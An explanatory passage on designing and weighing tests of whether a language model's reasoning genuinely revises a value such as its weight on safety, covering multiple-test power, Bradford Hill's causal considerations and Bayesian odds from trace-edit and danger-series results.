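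Drug regulators sometimes require success on every main measure of a trial. Hogan Lovells' *FDA explains how to use secondary endpoints in clinical trials*, a law firm's summary of FDA guidance, notes that such trials need no correction for multiple tests but are more likely to miss real effects. If the researcher requires six independent tests with 80% power each, a real value revision will pass all six only 26% of the time. For a shift as large as 35 points, she can raise that to about 80% by giving each test about 96% power, which takes only about 53 runs per condition instead of 30.

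A researcher who required a changed answer to pass every test would reject some real value revisions, however much data they collected. A model can revise a value without endorsing the result or producing fewer cycles. It can also fail a wording test for a good reason, such as when one wording implies a promise.

The best argument for weighing the tests together comes from epidemiology. In 1965 Austin Bradford Hill described nine considerations for judging whether an association, such as the one between smoking and lung cancer, is causal. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* explains that he did not intend them as strict rules, and that he gave particular weight to similar results reached in different ways. *Causal Inference in Non-Allergic Asthma Associated with Obesity* treats only one as a requirement, that the cause must come before the effect. In the plant case, the researcher can check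 this by forcing the model to answer early.

Weighing the test results is different from counting how many tests the model passed. Suppose the researcher initially thinks a changed weight and a mode effect are equally likely. The danger-series results are six times as likely under a changed weight as under a mode effect, and the trace-edit results are five times as likely. If the two sets of results are independent, the odds become 30 to 1 in favour of a changed weight. Consistency across five wordings doesn't affect these odds, because both explanations predict it. The six and five are judgments, though, and she should write them down before she sees the results.

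A sensible compromise is to require only what the definition of value revision requires and treat the other tests as supporting evidence. The shift must exceed the noise floor, remain when beliefs about the case match, and depend on a reason. Results on consistency across wordings, transitivity and endorsement then strengthen or weaken the verdict. If the provider shows only summaries of the traces, the researcher usually can't show that the shift depends on a reason. She can then report only that reasoning changed the weight the model gave to safety, for causes she couldn't identify.
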